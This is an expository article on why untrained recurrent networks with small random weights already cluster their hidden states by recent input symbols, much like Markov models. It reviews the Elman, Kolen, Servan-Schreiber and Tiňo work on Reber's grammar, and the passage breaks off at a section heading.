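# Markovian structure in untrained recurrent networks and its use as a baseline

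## Recurrent networks, their states and Markov models

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one symbol at a time, combining each new symbol with the activations of its hidden units from the previous step. These activations form the network's state, a vector that holds whatever the network retains of the sequence so far. The set of all possible states is the network's state space. To find out what a trained network has learned, researchers often run it over many sequences, collect the states and check whether they fall into groups.

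A recurrent network trained on strings from a grammar tends to have tidy clusters of states. Some of these clusters may predate training, even when they match the grammar and an analyst would naturally credit the training for them. An untrained network with small random weights already places two states close together when the last few symbols behind them agree, because each step shrinks the differences left by older symbols. Its states then behave much like the contexts of a Markov model, an older and simpler kind of predictor that uses only recent symbols. Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková describe this effect in *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks* and conclude that a trained network's performance means little until it is compared with Markov models and with predictors built from the same network before training. By "architectural bias" they mean structure in the states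 that comes from a network's architecture and initial weights rather than from learning.

### The Elman network

Most of this work uses a small network that Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, described. It has input units, hidden units and output units, plus a set of context units that hold a copy of the hidden activations from the previous step. Write x(t) for the input at step t, r(t) for the state and y(t) for the output. Two equations then define the network:

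r(t) = σ( W x(t) + V r(t−1) + b )

y(t) = σ( U r(t) + c )

W, V and U are matrices of weights, b and c are vectors of thresholds, and the network applies the function σ to each unit separately. Past inputs affect the network at time t only through the term V r(t−1).

The input is usually one-hot, meaning that the network has one input unit per symbol of the alphabet, and the unit for the current symbol is 1 while the rest are 0. With four symbols, the third is coded as (0, 0, 1, 0). All symbols are the same distance apart in this coding, so any similarity between symbols in the states does not come from the input. The product W x(t) is the column of W for the current symbol. Each symbol therefore adds its own fixed vector inside σ, and symbols differ in their effect only through these vectors.

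Elman's network and many of its successors use the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number into the interval from 0 to 1. A state of N logistic units is therefore a point inside an N-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is also common. It has the same S-shape but runs from −1 to 1, and its slope at the middle is 1 instead of 1/4. This slope affects how small "small weights" have to be.

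Recurrent networks start training with random weights, usually small ones. In the experiments that Tiňo and colleagues report, a network with 16 hidden units and a four-symbol alphabet has 384 weights and 20 thresholds, and the weights start at random values between −0.5 and 0.5. Tiňo, Hammer and Bodén, in *Markovian bias of neural-based architectures with feedback connections*, explain the small weights by noting that training has to push the network through a series of qualitative changes in its dynamics, and that the right series may be hard to reach if those dynamics are already complicated at the start. Below, a network counts as untrained as long as its input and recurrent weights are still random, even if someone has fitted an output stage on top.

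The usual task is next-symbol prediction. After each symbol, the network produces one output for each symbol in the alphabet, and dividing each output by their sum gives the probabilities for the next symbol. For example, outputs of 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 sum to 1.5, so the first symbol gets probability 0.9/1.5 = 0.6. Training adjusts the weights to bring the outputs closer to the symbol that followed. The task needs no labels beyond the sequence itself, and a network does better at it by keeping whatever information about the past helps predict the next symbol.

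### Clusters read as the states of an automaton

Elman's best-known experiment used 10,000 two- and three-word sentences, made from 29 words and joined without breaks. Each word was a one-hot vector, so the vectors for "cat" and "mouse" were no more alike than those for "cat" and "smash". After training the network for six passes through the text, he froze the weights, ran the sentences through once more, and averaged each word's 150 hidden activations over all its occurrences. Hierarchical clustering of the 29 averages split them into nouns and verbs, then the nouns into animate and inanimate, and the animates into humans and other animals.

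A footnote in the same article contains an early warning about such pictures. Tony Plate had pointed out to Elman that each hidden vector depends on the words before it, and that words of one category tend to follow the same kinds of words. Averaging each word's vectors over all its occurrences could therefore give members of a category similar vectors "even without learning". Elman advised checking the result by clustering the individual occurrences. This guards against an artefact of averaging, but it doesn't rule out that an untrained network's individual states would show similar structure.

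Other researchers compared the clusters to the states of a finite automaton, a machine with a finite list of states and a rule that gives the next state for each pair of current state and input symbol. In *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland trained an Elman network with only three hidden units on 60,000 strings from a small grammar that the psychologist Arthur Reber had devised. The grammar is a diagram of nodes joined by lettered arrows. Each of its five letters appears on two arrows, so the current letter alone does not determine what may follow. They then tested the network on 70,000 random strings, of which 0.3% were grammatical. It accepted all the grammatical strings and rejected all the others. When they clustered the hidden states, the groups matched the nodes of the grammar, whatever the current letter was.

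Within their cluster for one node, the states that followed VV, PS, XS and SXS formed separate subgroups. Unlike the state of an ordinary automaton, the network's state still depended on the path the string had taken to reach that node. They also noted that the states grouped by letter before any training, but this had little effect on how others interpreted clusters at the time.

Giles, Miller and colleagues, in *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, gave a procedure for extracting an automaton from a trained recurrent network. They used second-order networks, in which the weights act on products of a hidden activation and an input, and trained them to accept or reject whole strings. They then cut the range of each hidden unit into q equal parts, which divides the state space of N units into q^N boxes. Each box that the network visits becomes a state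 of the automaton, the moves between boxes become its transitions, and a standard algorithm merges redundant states. On an unknown grammar with ten states, the trained networks usually misclassified less than 1% of the 65,535 strings of up to 15 symbols. The extracted automaton that Giles and colleagues chose was identical to the one behind the grammar, so it made no errors. Watrous and Kuhn, in *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks*, demonstrated another extraction method in the same period.

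There were good reasons to take this reading seriously. A recurrent network and an automaton have the same form, since both compute the next state from the current state and the current symbol. Training on prediction also creates some pressure to group histories that have the same continuations. And when an extracted automaton is more accurate on new strings than the network it came from, it looks like the rule the network was approximating. However, the result depended on the analyst's choice of q. For the ten-state grammar, the right automaton appeared at q = 2 in one network and at q = 2, 3 and 4 in another, while other values of q gave automata that were all different and mostly had more than 100 states. Giles and colleagues therefore preferred the small automaton that recurred most often across settings. They hypothesized that the network begins to divide its state space into distinct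 clusters during training. A recurring automaton is consistent with that hypothesis but doesn't test whether the clusters form during training.

### Markov models of fixed order

The rival explanation for clusters needs no grammar and no automaton of any subtlety. A Markov model of order L predicts the next symbol from the last L symbols and ignores everything earlier:

P(next symbol | whole history) = P(next symbol | last L symbols)

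The context is the string of the last L symbols. To build the model, one counts how often each symbol follows each context that occurs in a training sequence, and uses the relative frequencies as predictions.

In Reber's grammar, the last two letters determine the node, though the last letter alone does not. For example, an S that follows T or S leads back to a node where S may repeat, while an S that follows X or P ends the string. A table of two-letter contexts, filled in from grammatical strings, would therefore have classified all 70,000 test strings correctly, as the trained network did. This makes the test score weak evidence that the network had found the nodes. The clusters are better evidence because they put VV and PS together, whereas a grouping by recent symbols would separate them, since they have no letter in common.

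The weakness of fixed-order models is that the number of contexts grows exponentially with the order. An alphabet of A symbols has A^L contexts of length L, and each needs its own set of next-symbol probabilities. With four symbols, there are 4 contexts at order 1 and 1,024 at order 5. One of the training sequences that Tiňo and colleagues used has 8,000 symbols, which gives fewer than eight occurrences per context on average at order 5, too few to estimate four probabilities well. Increasing the order by one divides the data by four again, even in contexts where the extra symbol doesn't help prediction.

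### Contexts of variable length

A variable memory length Markov model (VLMM) predicts the next symbol from the last few symbols and uses a longer context only where that improves the prediction. Any VLMM with maximum depth L is equivalent to some Markov model of order L, but it may need far fewer contexts.

The contexts of a VLMM form a prediction suffix tree. The root is the empty context, its children are contexts of one symbol, and each further level adds the symbol one position further back in the history. Every node stores a probability for each possible next symbol. To make a prediction, the model starts at the root and follows the history backwards from the latest symbol until no branch matches, then uses the probabilities at the deepest node it reached.

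What remains is to decide which branches to grow. Take a context w and a longer candidate aw, in which the symbol a comes just before w. Ron, Singer and Tishby, in *The Power of Amnesia*, score the candidate as follows:

score(aw) = P(aw) × Σₛ P(s|aw) log₂ [ P(s|aw) / P(s|w) ]

The sum over all possible next symbols s is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of predictions, a standard measure of how much a forecaster loses by using the second set when the first is correct. It is zero when the two sets are identical. The factor P(aw), the share of positions at which the longer context occurs, keeps the model from using memory on contexts that change the predictions a lot but rarely occur. If the score reaches a chosen threshold, aw goes into the tree. The probabilities come from counts, with one added to every count so that no symbol has probability zero.

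A longer article of the same name by Ron, Singer and Tishby (1996) illustrates the rule with a two-symbol source. After a 1, the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever came earlier. After a 0, the probabilities depend on the symbol before that 0. In the table, 10 means a 1 followed by a 0. The scores come from the formula above.

| Context | Share of positions | P(next is 0) | P(next is 1) | Score against the shorter context |
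|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 00 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.047 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.047 |
| 01 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 11 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

For the context 00, the divergence is 0.75 × log₂(0.75/0.5) + 0.25 × log₂(0.25/0.5), which is about 0.189, and a quarter of that is 0.047. With a threshold of 0.01, the tree includes 00 and 10 and excludes 01 and 11. The finished model has three working contexts (1, 00 and 10) instead of the full second-order model's four. The saving is trivial here but grows quickly with depth.

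In this example, the context 0 gives exactly the same predictions as the root, so it scores zero, and an algorithm that stopped at the first zero would never reach 00 and 10. Ron and colleagues therefore keep testing longer contexts down to a maximum depth, and drop a branch only when its context is too rare. The 1996 article replaces the divergence with a simpler test of whether some next symbol becomes substantially more likely in the longer context, and proves that the resulting algorithm learns such sources efficiently.

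On real text, letting the context length vary greatly reduces the number of states. Ron and colleagues ran the first version of the method on the Bible, with 26 letters and the blank as the alphabet, and got a model with fewer than 3,000 states. Some of its contexts are two letters long, such as "qu", and others run to eight or nine characters, such as "shall be". A full model of order 9 over the same alphabet would have 27^9 contexts, about 7.6 trillion.

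### Measuring prediction

Comparing a network with a Markov model takes a score that applies to both. Tiňo and colleagues use the normalized negative log-likelihood, or NNL. For each symbol of a test sequence, take the probability that the model gave to the symbol that actually came next, take the negative logarithm to the base of the alphabet size A, and average over the sequence:

NNL = −(1/n) Σ log_A P(the symbol that came next | the history)

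n is the number of predictions. Suppose a model on a four-symbol alphabet assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1 to the correct next symbol in three predictions. Its NNL is (0.5 + 1 + 0)/3 = 0.5. Perfect prediction scores 0 and uniform guessing scores 1, whatever the size of the alphabet. A model can score above 1 if it assigns high probability to wrong symbols.

On the two-symbol source above, a first-order Markov model has an NNL of 1 in the long run, no better than guessing, because the previous symbol alone gives no information about the next. The three-context VLMM has an NNL of about 0.906, and no predictor can do better because the remaining uncertainty is chance. The difference of 0.094 is the sum of the scores for adding 00 and 10 to the tree, 0.047 each. The score for lengthening a context is therefore the amount of average surprise that the extra symbol removes, in the same units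 as the NNL when the alphabet has two symbols.

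## Why small random weights sort inputs by their most recent symbols

An untrained recurrent network groups histories by their suffix, the last few symbols read, much as a variable memory length Markov model is designed to do. The network does this without being designed to, because it applies the same function every time it reads the same symbol.

### One map per symbol

With a finite alphabet, the input term W x(t) in the network's update has only as many possible values as there are symbols. One can therefore fix a symbol s and treat the update as a function of the old state alone:

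f_s(r) = σ( V r + w_s + b )

Here w_s is the column of W that belongs to s. Tiňo and colleagues rewrite the network in this way, as a family of fixed-input maps. A network with a four-symbol alphabet has four of them, which differ only in the shift w_s, and each takes the whole state space into some part of itself. (In the second-order networks that Giles and colleagues used, the symbol changes the matrix too.)

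The network reads a sequence by applying these maps in turn. If it starts in state r₀ and reads a, then b, then c, it ends in state f_c(f_b(f_a(r₀))). The map of the latest symbol is always outermost.

### Addresses on the Sierpinski triangle

An iterated function system is a finite set of maps applied one after another in some order. Michael Barnsley developed their theory in the 1980s to produce fractals. Kolen (1994), in *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space*, pointed out that a recurrent network with a finite set of inputs is a nonlinear iterated function system, and that Barnsley's way of labelling points explains why the network's states form clusters.

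Kolen's illustration is the Sierpinski triangle, which comes from three maps of the unit square:

Map 1: (x, y) → (0.5x, 0.5y + 0.5)

Map 2: (x, y) → (0.5x, 0.5y)

Map 3: (x, y) → (0.5x + 0.5, 0.5y)

Each map shrinks the square to half its width. Map 1 puts the copy in the upper left corner, map 2 in the lower left and map 3 in the lower right. Applying all three maps to the square leaves three half-size squares, and applying them again leaves nine quarter-size ones. Repeating this forever leaves the triangle. It is the attractor of the system, the set that the three maps together carry exactly onto itself. Tiňo and Hammer, in *Architectural Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, recall that there is exactly one such set whenever every map is a contraction, meaning that it multiplies the distance between any two points by at most a fixed factor below 1. That factor is the map's contraction coefficient,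 which is 0.5 for all three maps here.

The address of a point in the triangle is the list of maps that lead to it, with the last map applied written first. Every point whose address begins with 1 lies in the upper left copy. Those whose address begins with 1, 3 lie in the lower right part of that copy, and so on down to single points. The last map comes first because each new map moves the result of the earlier maps into its own corner.

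The table follows three short histories, all starting from the corner (0, 0).

| Maps in the order applied | End point | Address begins |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 1 | (0.25, 0.5) | 1, 3, 2 |
| 1, 3, 1 | (0.25, 0.625) | 1, 3, 1 |
| 2, 3, 2 | (0.25, 0) | 2, 3, 2 |

The first two histories differ only in their oldest step and end 0.125 apart, while the first and last differ only in their newest step and end 0.5 apart.

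In a network, the input symbols serve as the map numbers, so the latest symbol is the first element of the state's address. Kolen concluded that if the maps are contractions, one can predict from the mathematics alone that states will cluster by their most recent symbols, whatever the task. He then tested this on networks with random weights.

The input sequence also affects the picture, because a region fills up only if the corresponding suffix occurs. Tiňo (1999), in *Spatial Representation of Symbolic Sequences through Iterative Function Systems*, starts from H. J. Jeffrey's method for drawing DNA. Each of the four bases is assigned a corner of a square, and the current point moves halfway towards the corner of each base in the sequence. Every two-base string then has its own small square, one of 16, and the number of points in that square is the number of times the string occurs. Tiňo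 drew 20,000 random symbols with equal probabilities, and the points covered the large square evenly. When he gave one of the four symbols a probability of only 1/31, the points formed a noisy Sierpinski triangle, because the squares for strings containing the rare symbol stayed almost empty. The maps were the same both times and nothing had been trained, so the difference came entirely from the input statistics.

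### The effect of a shared suffix

Suppose that every fixed-input map is a contraction with a coefficient of at most C, where C is below 1. For any symbol s and any two states p and q, this means

‖f_s(p) − f_s(q)‖ ≤ C ‖p − q‖

Suppose two histories end in the same n symbols s₁, s₂, …, sₙ. The symbols before these may be entirely different, and there may be more of them in one history than in the other. Let p₀ and q₀ be the network's states just before the shared symbols.

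1. Both runs read s₁, so the same map acts on both states, and their distance is now at most C ‖p₀ − q₀‖.
2. Both runs read s₂. The distance shrinks by at least the factor C again and is at most C² ‖p₀ − q₀‖.
3. After all n shared symbols, the distance is at most Cⁿ ‖p₀ − q₀‖.

The starting distance cannot exceed D, the diameter of the state space, which is the largest distance between any two possible states. Therefore

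‖pₙ − qₙ‖ ≤ Cⁿ D

For N logistic units, D is √N, the diagonal of the cube that contains the states.

Each additional shared symbol multiplies the limit on the distance between the two states by C, regardless of the older symbols and the starting state. If the symbols' maps have different contraction coefficients, the product of the coefficients along the suffix replaces Cⁿ, and some suffixes bring the states together faster than others of the same length.

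Grouping histories by suffix helps prediction only if those with the same recent symbols tend to continue in the same way. Tiňo and Dorffner, in *Building Predictive Models from Fractal Representations of Symbolic Sequences*, call this a Markov assumption and deliberately build it into their predictor by mapping strings with longer common suffixes to closer points. The same assumption is built into a network with small random weights, even though nobody chose it to suit the data.

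The same reasoning bounds the error from ignoring all but the last L symbols. Let one copy of the network read a whole sequence, and let another start in r₀ and read only the last L symbols. The first copy is in some state p when those L symbols begin. Both copies then read the same symbols, so their final states are at most C^L ‖p − r₀‖ ≤ C^L D apart. With an alphabet of A symbols, the second copy can end in at most A^L different states. The full network therefore always stays within C^L D of a finite-state machine that remembers only the last L symbols.

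In their later overview of networks with feedback, Tiňo and colleagues extend the argument from states to outputs. If the readout, which turns a state into a prediction, magnifies distances by at most a factor κ, then histories that share their last n symbols get outputs at most κ Cⁿ D apart. The network's predictions therefore also depend mostly on recent symbols. *Recurrent Neural Networks with Small Weights Implement Definite Memory Machines* (Hammer and Tiňo, 2003) gives the general theory for devices whose output depends only on the last L symbols.

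### A one-unit example

Consider a single unit with the update

r' = 0.5 r + 0.5 x

where x is 0 or 1. It has no squashing function, and it is the one-dimensional case of the maps that Tiňo uses for symbol sequences. Reading a 0 moves the state halfway towards 0, and reading a 1 moves it halfway towards 1.

Starting from r = 0 and applying the update repeatedly gives

r(t) = x(t)/2 + x(t−1)/4 + x(t−2)/8 + …

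Written in binary, the state has the latest symbol as its first digit after the point, the symbol before that as its second, and so on. For the input 0, 1, 1, 0, the states are 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.375. The final state is 0.0110 in binary, which is the input read backwards, although this input is the same in both directions. For 1, 1, 0, 0, the final state is 0.1875, or 0.0011 in binary.

If two histories share their last k symbols, their states agree in the first k binary digits and so lie within 2⁻ᵏ of each other. This is the general bound CⁿD with C = 0.5, D = 1 and n = k. In this linear example each shared symbol exactly halves the distance, whereas in a network with a squashing function CⁿD is only an upper limit.

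When one symbol keeps repeating, the state approaches a fixed point, which is 0 for repeated 0s and 1 for repeated 1s. The same holds for any contraction, so in a network with small weights, each symbol has one state that the network approaches as that symbol repeats.

### How small the weights have to be

To find C for a real network, take two states p and q and let the network read the same symbol s from each. The inputs to σ are V p + w_s + b and V q + w_s + b. Their difference is V(p − q), because the input weights and thresholds cancel. Two steps then bound the distance between the new states:

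1. The matrix V can lengthen p − q by at most its largest singular value, which is the greatest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector. Call it α.
2. The function σ acts on each unit separately, and it multiplies the difference at each unit by at most its steepest slope, m.

The distance after the update is therefore at most α m ‖p − q‖, and every fixed-input map is a contraction if

α × m < 1

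Tiňo and Hammer prove this condition as a lemma. With the logistic function, whose slope is at most 1/4, α must be below 4. With tanh, α must be below 1, so weights small enough for a logistic network can be too large for a tanh network.

The condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary. A unit has a slope of 1/4 only when its total input is 0, and large input weights or thresholds push it to flatter parts of the curve, where it shrinks differences more. Tiňo and Hammer note that some of the maps could expand distances, as long as every loop in the process that generates the input shrinks them overall.

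Tiňo and colleagues used 16 logistic units with random starting weights between −0.5 and 0.5. If every value in that range is equally likely, the weights have mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√12, or about 0.289. By a standard result, the largest singular value of a large N × N matrix of independent random entries with mean 0 and standard deviation s is close to 2s√N. Here that is 2 × 0.289 × 4, or about 2.3. Multiplying by the slope of 1/4 gives C ≈ 0.58. The diameter of the state space is √16 = 4.

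The formula is exact only in the limit of very large matrices. For a typical 16 × 16 matrix, finite-size corrections lower the value from 2.3 to about 2.1, and most draws fall within about 0.3 of that. A draw above 4, which would break the condition, is extremely unlikely. The table gives the largest possible distance between two states for both 2.1 and 2.3.

| Shared symbols n | Bound for α = 2.3 (C = 0.58) | Bound for α = 2.1 (C = 0.525) |
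|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.017 | 0.006 |

With C = 0.58, a memory of L = 11 symbols is enough to keep the finite-memory copy within 0.01 of the full network. The copy may still have up to 4¹¹ states, about 4.2 million.

α is small because the weights have random signs as well as small values. If all 256 recurrent weights were 0.5, α would be 8 and α × m would be 2, so the condition would fail. Network size matters too, because α grows with √N. For the same range of weights, the estimate of C is about 0.82 at 32 units, the largest network that Tiňo and colleagues tried, and reaches 1 at 48 units. Beyond that, the condition no longer guarantees contraction, although the network may still contract.

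These bounds describe the worst case, and typical distances are much smaller. The states of an untrained network stay near the middle of the cube, far from its corners, and V stretches an average direction by about 1.15, half as much as its worst direction. A rough calculation for the 16-unit network gives these typical distances:

- about 0.4 between two states whose latest symbols differ
- about 0.1 when the latest symbol is the same and the one before it differs
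- about 0.03 when the last two symbols are the same and the third from the end differs

Each additional symbol that two sequences share, counting back from the latest, cuts the distance between their hidden states by a factor of about four. The states therefore form nested clusters, with one large group for each latest symbol, smaller groups inside it for the symbol before, and so on until the groups are too close together to tell apart.

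### Different histories can still end up close together

The inequality implies that histories with a long common suffix have nearby states, but nearby states need not come from histories with a common suffix. In the one-unit example, the histories 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 differ in every symbol, yet they lead to the states 0.46875 and 0.5, which are only about 0.03 apart.

With the update r' = 0.5r + 0.5x, reading a 0 puts the state between 0 and 0.5, and reading a 1 puts it between 0.5 and 1. The two ranges touch, so histories with different latest symbols can lead to nearly identical states. With r' = 0.4r + 0.6x the ranges run from 0 to 0.4 and from 0.6 to 1, so a gap of at least 0.2 always separates such histories. With r' = 0.8r + 0.2x the ranges overlap between 0.2 and 0.8. A state of 0.5 followed by a 0 and a state of 0.25 followed by a 1 both lead to 0.4, and no readout could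 tell from that state which symbol came last. All three updates are contractions, so contraction alone does not keep the ranges apart. Tiňo keeps the coefficient on the previous state at 1/2 or below, where the ranges at most touch.

Tiňo and Hammer show that the images are sure to stay apart if every two columns of W are more than α√N apart, which is the most that V can spread out the state space. For the 16-unit network, two random columns are typically about 1.6 apart, while α√N is about 9, so the condition fails by a wide margin. The clusters may still be separate, because the condition covers states anywhere in the cube and the network visits only a small region near its centre. The typical distances above, 0.4 between groups and 0.1 within them, suggest that the latest symbol still separates the states well, but this is based on a rough estimate for random weights and the theorem does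 not guarantee it.

Contraction therefore needs small recurrent weights, while separation needs input weights that are large enough by comparison. Shrinking all the weights together strengthens the contraction but also moves the states closer together. If the weight range is −0.05 to 0.05, the estimate of C falls to about 0.06. States with different latest symbols are then typically only about 0.04 apart, and a difference one symbol further back moves the state by about 0.001. The states are still sorted by suffix, but a clustering algorithm or a readout would need very fine resolution to use anything beyond the latest symbol. With all weights and thresholds at zero, the contraction inequality still holds, but every history leads to the same point, the centre of the cube.

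Kolen therefore argued that, because learning usually starts from small weights, much of the training time goes into moving the maps far enough apart to encode different histories.

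## The clusters that early researchers found before training

Between 1988 and 1999, at least three groups of researchers reported that the states of a recurrent network form clusters before training, but they disagreed about what this meant. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues treated it as the starting point of learning, while Kolen took it as a reason to stop attributing clusters to learning at all. Both worked with Reber's grammar, and much of the dispute depends on the grammar's details.

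### The Reber grammar

The grammar has six nodes, numbered 0 to 5. Each string, such as TXS, PTVV or TSXXTVPS, follows lettered arrows from node 0 to node 5. In the network experiments, a begin marker precedes the first letter, and the network also has to predict an end marker after the last one. The table gives the node that a string has reached, numbered as in *Encoding Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks* (Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland, 1989).

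| Latest letter | Letter before it | Node reached | What may follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | begin marker | 1 | S or X |
| T | P, T or X | 2 | T or V |
| P | begin marker | 2 | T or V |
| P | V | 3 | S or X |
| S | T or S | 1 | S or X |
| S | X or P | 5 | end |
| X | T or S | 3 | S or X |
| X | X or P | 2 | T or V |
| V | P, T or X | 4 | P or V |
| V | V | 5 | end |

Six of the 18 possible pairs, counting the begin marker as a letter, lead to node 2, and three lead to each of nodes 1, 3, 4 and 5.

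Nodes 1 and 3 allow the same next letters, but an S from node 1 leads back to node 1, while an S from node 3 ends the string. A network that gives the two nodes the same state therefore predicts the next letter correctly but gets the one after it wrong. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues found that networks with three hidden units occasionally gave both nodes the same state after training, and could no longer tell the first X of a string from the second.

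### The same network before and after training

In the 1988 experiment, Servan-Schreiber and colleagues ran a cluster analysis on one network at several stages of training. To keep the diagrams readable, they used only the part of the grammar that follows an initial T, which left 12 strings of at most seven letters. They recorded the network's state after each letter, measured the Euclidean distance between every pair of states and applied hierarchical clustering, which joins the closest states first and then joins the resulting groups into larger ones.

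Before training, each letter already had its own cluster of states, subdivided by the path of letters that had come before. The researchers wrote that the network encodes this path "independently of any error correcting procedure". The scale of distances went up to only 0.6, which they attributed to the small initial weights. The rough estimate for an untrained 16-unit network, a distance of about 0.4 between states with different latest symbols, is of the same order. They expected larger initial weights to make the path more visible before training, but this holds only while the weights are small enough for the network to remain contractive.

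Servan-Schreiber and colleagues argued in their 1989 report that the trained network's subgroups for different paths to the same node came from the recurrent connections in its architecture. The subgroups did nothing to reduce the network's prediction error, so back-propagation, which trains the network by reducing that error, would not be expected to create them.

They also measured how quickly an untrained network settles when it reads the same letter repeatedly. With random weights between −0.5 and 0.5, a network with three hidden units reached a stable state, to two decimal places, after three repetitions on average. A network with 15 units took eight. A contraction approaching its fixed point behaves this way, and the larger network's slower settling fits the estimate that the contraction coefficient grows with the square root of the number of units. The researchers saw that this matters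 for strings such as PSSSP and TSSST, in which the last letter has to match the first. An untrained network's states differ between the two strings at every S, but the difference shrinks with each one.

In the diagram for the small grammar, S and V were in separate clusters at epoch 0. After 700 epochs of training, the state after a final S was grouped with the state after a final V, since both predict the end marker. This is direct evidence that training can group states that follow different letters, because the network, the strings and the method of analysis were the same both times. However, it comes from one network and a diagram that the researchers read by eye.

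### Networks that were never trained

Kolen left training out altogether. He took a network with two hidden units, so that each state is a point in a square, and drew its parameters from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. He then made three kinds of plots:

1. For each of the five letters, he plotted where that letter's map sends a grid of 15 × 15 points that covers the square.
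2. He applied the five maps in random order, each with probability 0.2, discarded the first 100 points and plotted the last 500. This approximates the attractor.
3. He ran all Reber strings of up to eight letters, 43 in total, and plotted the states separately for each node of the grammar.

The states formed clear clumps and looked much like the points from random letter sequences. Kolen noted that a readout that divides the square with straight lines would have trouble separating grammatical strings from ungrammatical ones. In his cluster diagram, strings with the same last two letters formed a single branch. He argued that because those two letters determine the node, the clustering "comes for free" once the maps no longer overlap.

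Readers can check this from the weights he printed. The largest singular value of the recurrent matrix is about 1.09 and the slope of the logistic function is at most 1/4, so the contraction coefficient is at most 0.27. The five maps send the square to five regions that do not overlap. Each map is also one-to-one, so the regions for different pairs of letters do not overlap either. Anyone who knows the weights could therefore read the last two letters from the state and look up the node.

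He repeated the analysis with a sequential cascaded network, a second-order network in which each letter has its own recurrent matrix. The regions varied more in shape and orientation, but the states were again organized hierarchically by recent letters. All five matrices he printed have a largest singular value below 2, so every map has a coefficient below 0.5.

Kolen expected the same from any recurrent network that works in discrete steps on a finite set of inputs, but his examples don't establish this. He showed one random draw of each type, and his networks had two units, few enough for weights with standard deviation 1 to give contractions. By the large-matrix estimate, weights with the same standard deviation would reach the limit of the guarantee at about four units. His explanation covers larger networks only if their weights are small enough.

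### Recursive sentences and the name "architectural bias"

The effect got its name from Christiansen and Chater's *Toward a Connectionist Model of Recursion in Human Linguistic Performance* (1999). They trained Elman networks to predict the next word in simple artificial languages with recursive sentences, and compared three kinds of recursion. In centre-embedding, the first noun belongs to the last verb, as in "the mouse that the cat chased squeaked". In cross-dependency, which occurs in Dutch, the first noun belongs to the first verb and the second noun to the second. In right-branching sentences, such as "the cat chased the mouse that ate the cheese", related words stay close together. The networks also had more difficulty with the kinds that people find harder.

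They then applied discriminant analysis to the networks' states before and after training. This method looks for the combinations of activations that best separate groups the analyst has defined, so it can detect a distinction that matters for the task even when another is more prominent in the states. Cluster analysis shows whichever grouping is strongest. According to Tiňo and colleagues, the two researchers concluded that some useful features of the state space were present before training and called this the architectural bias of recurrent networks, but did not explain it. The two researchers recommended comparing a network's states before and after training.

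The suffix explanation is harder to apply to recursive sentences than to Reber's grammar, because no fixed number of recent words is enough for all of them. If untrained states are grouped by suffix, they should be most useful for right-branching and shallow sentences. In a deeply embedded sentence, the first noun is the furthest from its verb, so it has left the weakest trace in the network's state by the time that verb appears.

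Manolios and Fanelli's 1994 article, *First Order Recurrent Neural Networks and Deterministic Finite State Automata*, may be a fourth report of structure before learning. Tiňo and Hammer cite it among the works that observed such structure, but they name only the other three groups when listing who first reported it. Tiňo and colleagues cite it only for extracting automata.

### What training deserves credit for

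Kolen criticized how researchers had described the clusters in trained networks. *Finite State Automata and Simple Recurrent Networks* (Cleeremans, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland, 1989) presents the node clusters as representations that developed in the hidden units and omits the diagram from before training, so a reader of that article alone would credit training with all the structure. Kolen replied that the most cited discovery of recurrent networks was "a property independent of its training", and that a network seems to adapt to its task by adjusting its readout.

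This is fair to the article but less fair to the researchers, who had already attributed the clusters by letter and by path to the architecture. It also treats grouping by recent letters and grouping by node as the same thing. In an untrained network, the states that belong to node 2 are spread over the regions for P, T and X, and each of those regions also contains states of another node. The trained three-unit network had a single cluster for node 2, whatever the latest letter. The last two letters are enough to identify the node, but an untrained network doesn't group together the six pairs that lead to node 2.

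The claim about the readout has a similar problem. Kolen points out that one can always construct an output function that labels a random network's clusters correctly, by listing the regions that belong to each node. An Elman network's readout can't learn such a list, because each output unit computes one weighted sum and so divides the state space with a single flat boundary. In his two-unit network, the output for T would need a straight line separating all the states of node 2 from those of nodes 1, 3, 4 and 5. Kolen accepts that training has to arrange the clusters to suit a single-layer readout.

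An experiment with a length limit shows how much the states can change. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues trained a 15-unit network on 21 of the 43 strings of up to eight letters. After TSSXXV, a string may continue with P or V. After TSSSXXV, only V is possible, because ending in PS would make the string nine letters long. The trained network gave P and V activations of 0.54 and 0.48 after TSSXXV, and 0.02 and 0.97 after TSSSXXV.

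These two strings share their last five letters. In an untrained network of about this size, each shared letter typically reduces the distance between two states by a factor of four, which would leave the states about 0.0004 apart. In the trained network they are about 0.5 apart, based on the published activations. The untrained figure is a rough estimate, but the trained distance is about a thousand times larger, and adjusting the readout could not have caused that difference.

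Other results from the same group support Kolen by showing how much of the initial order can survive training. In *Graded State Machines*, Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1991) call the match between clusters and nodes in their three-unit network "rather the exception than the rule". With 15 hidden units, the network still accepted every grammatical string and rejected every other one, but only nodes 4 and 5 seemed to have a single cluster each. The states at nodes 1, 2 and 3 were grouped by the arrow that led to the node. Node 4 has only one incoming arrow, a V, so sorting by latest letter would give it a single cluster anyway. Training had clearly merged states with different latest letters only at node 5. Cleeremans and colleagues report the same tendency and conclude that node clusters appear only when a network has very few spare units.

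Training therefore merges letters within a node and magnifies the differences needed for prediction. The grouping by recent letters exists before training and often remains visible afterwards.

### Whether the clusters are the states of an automaton

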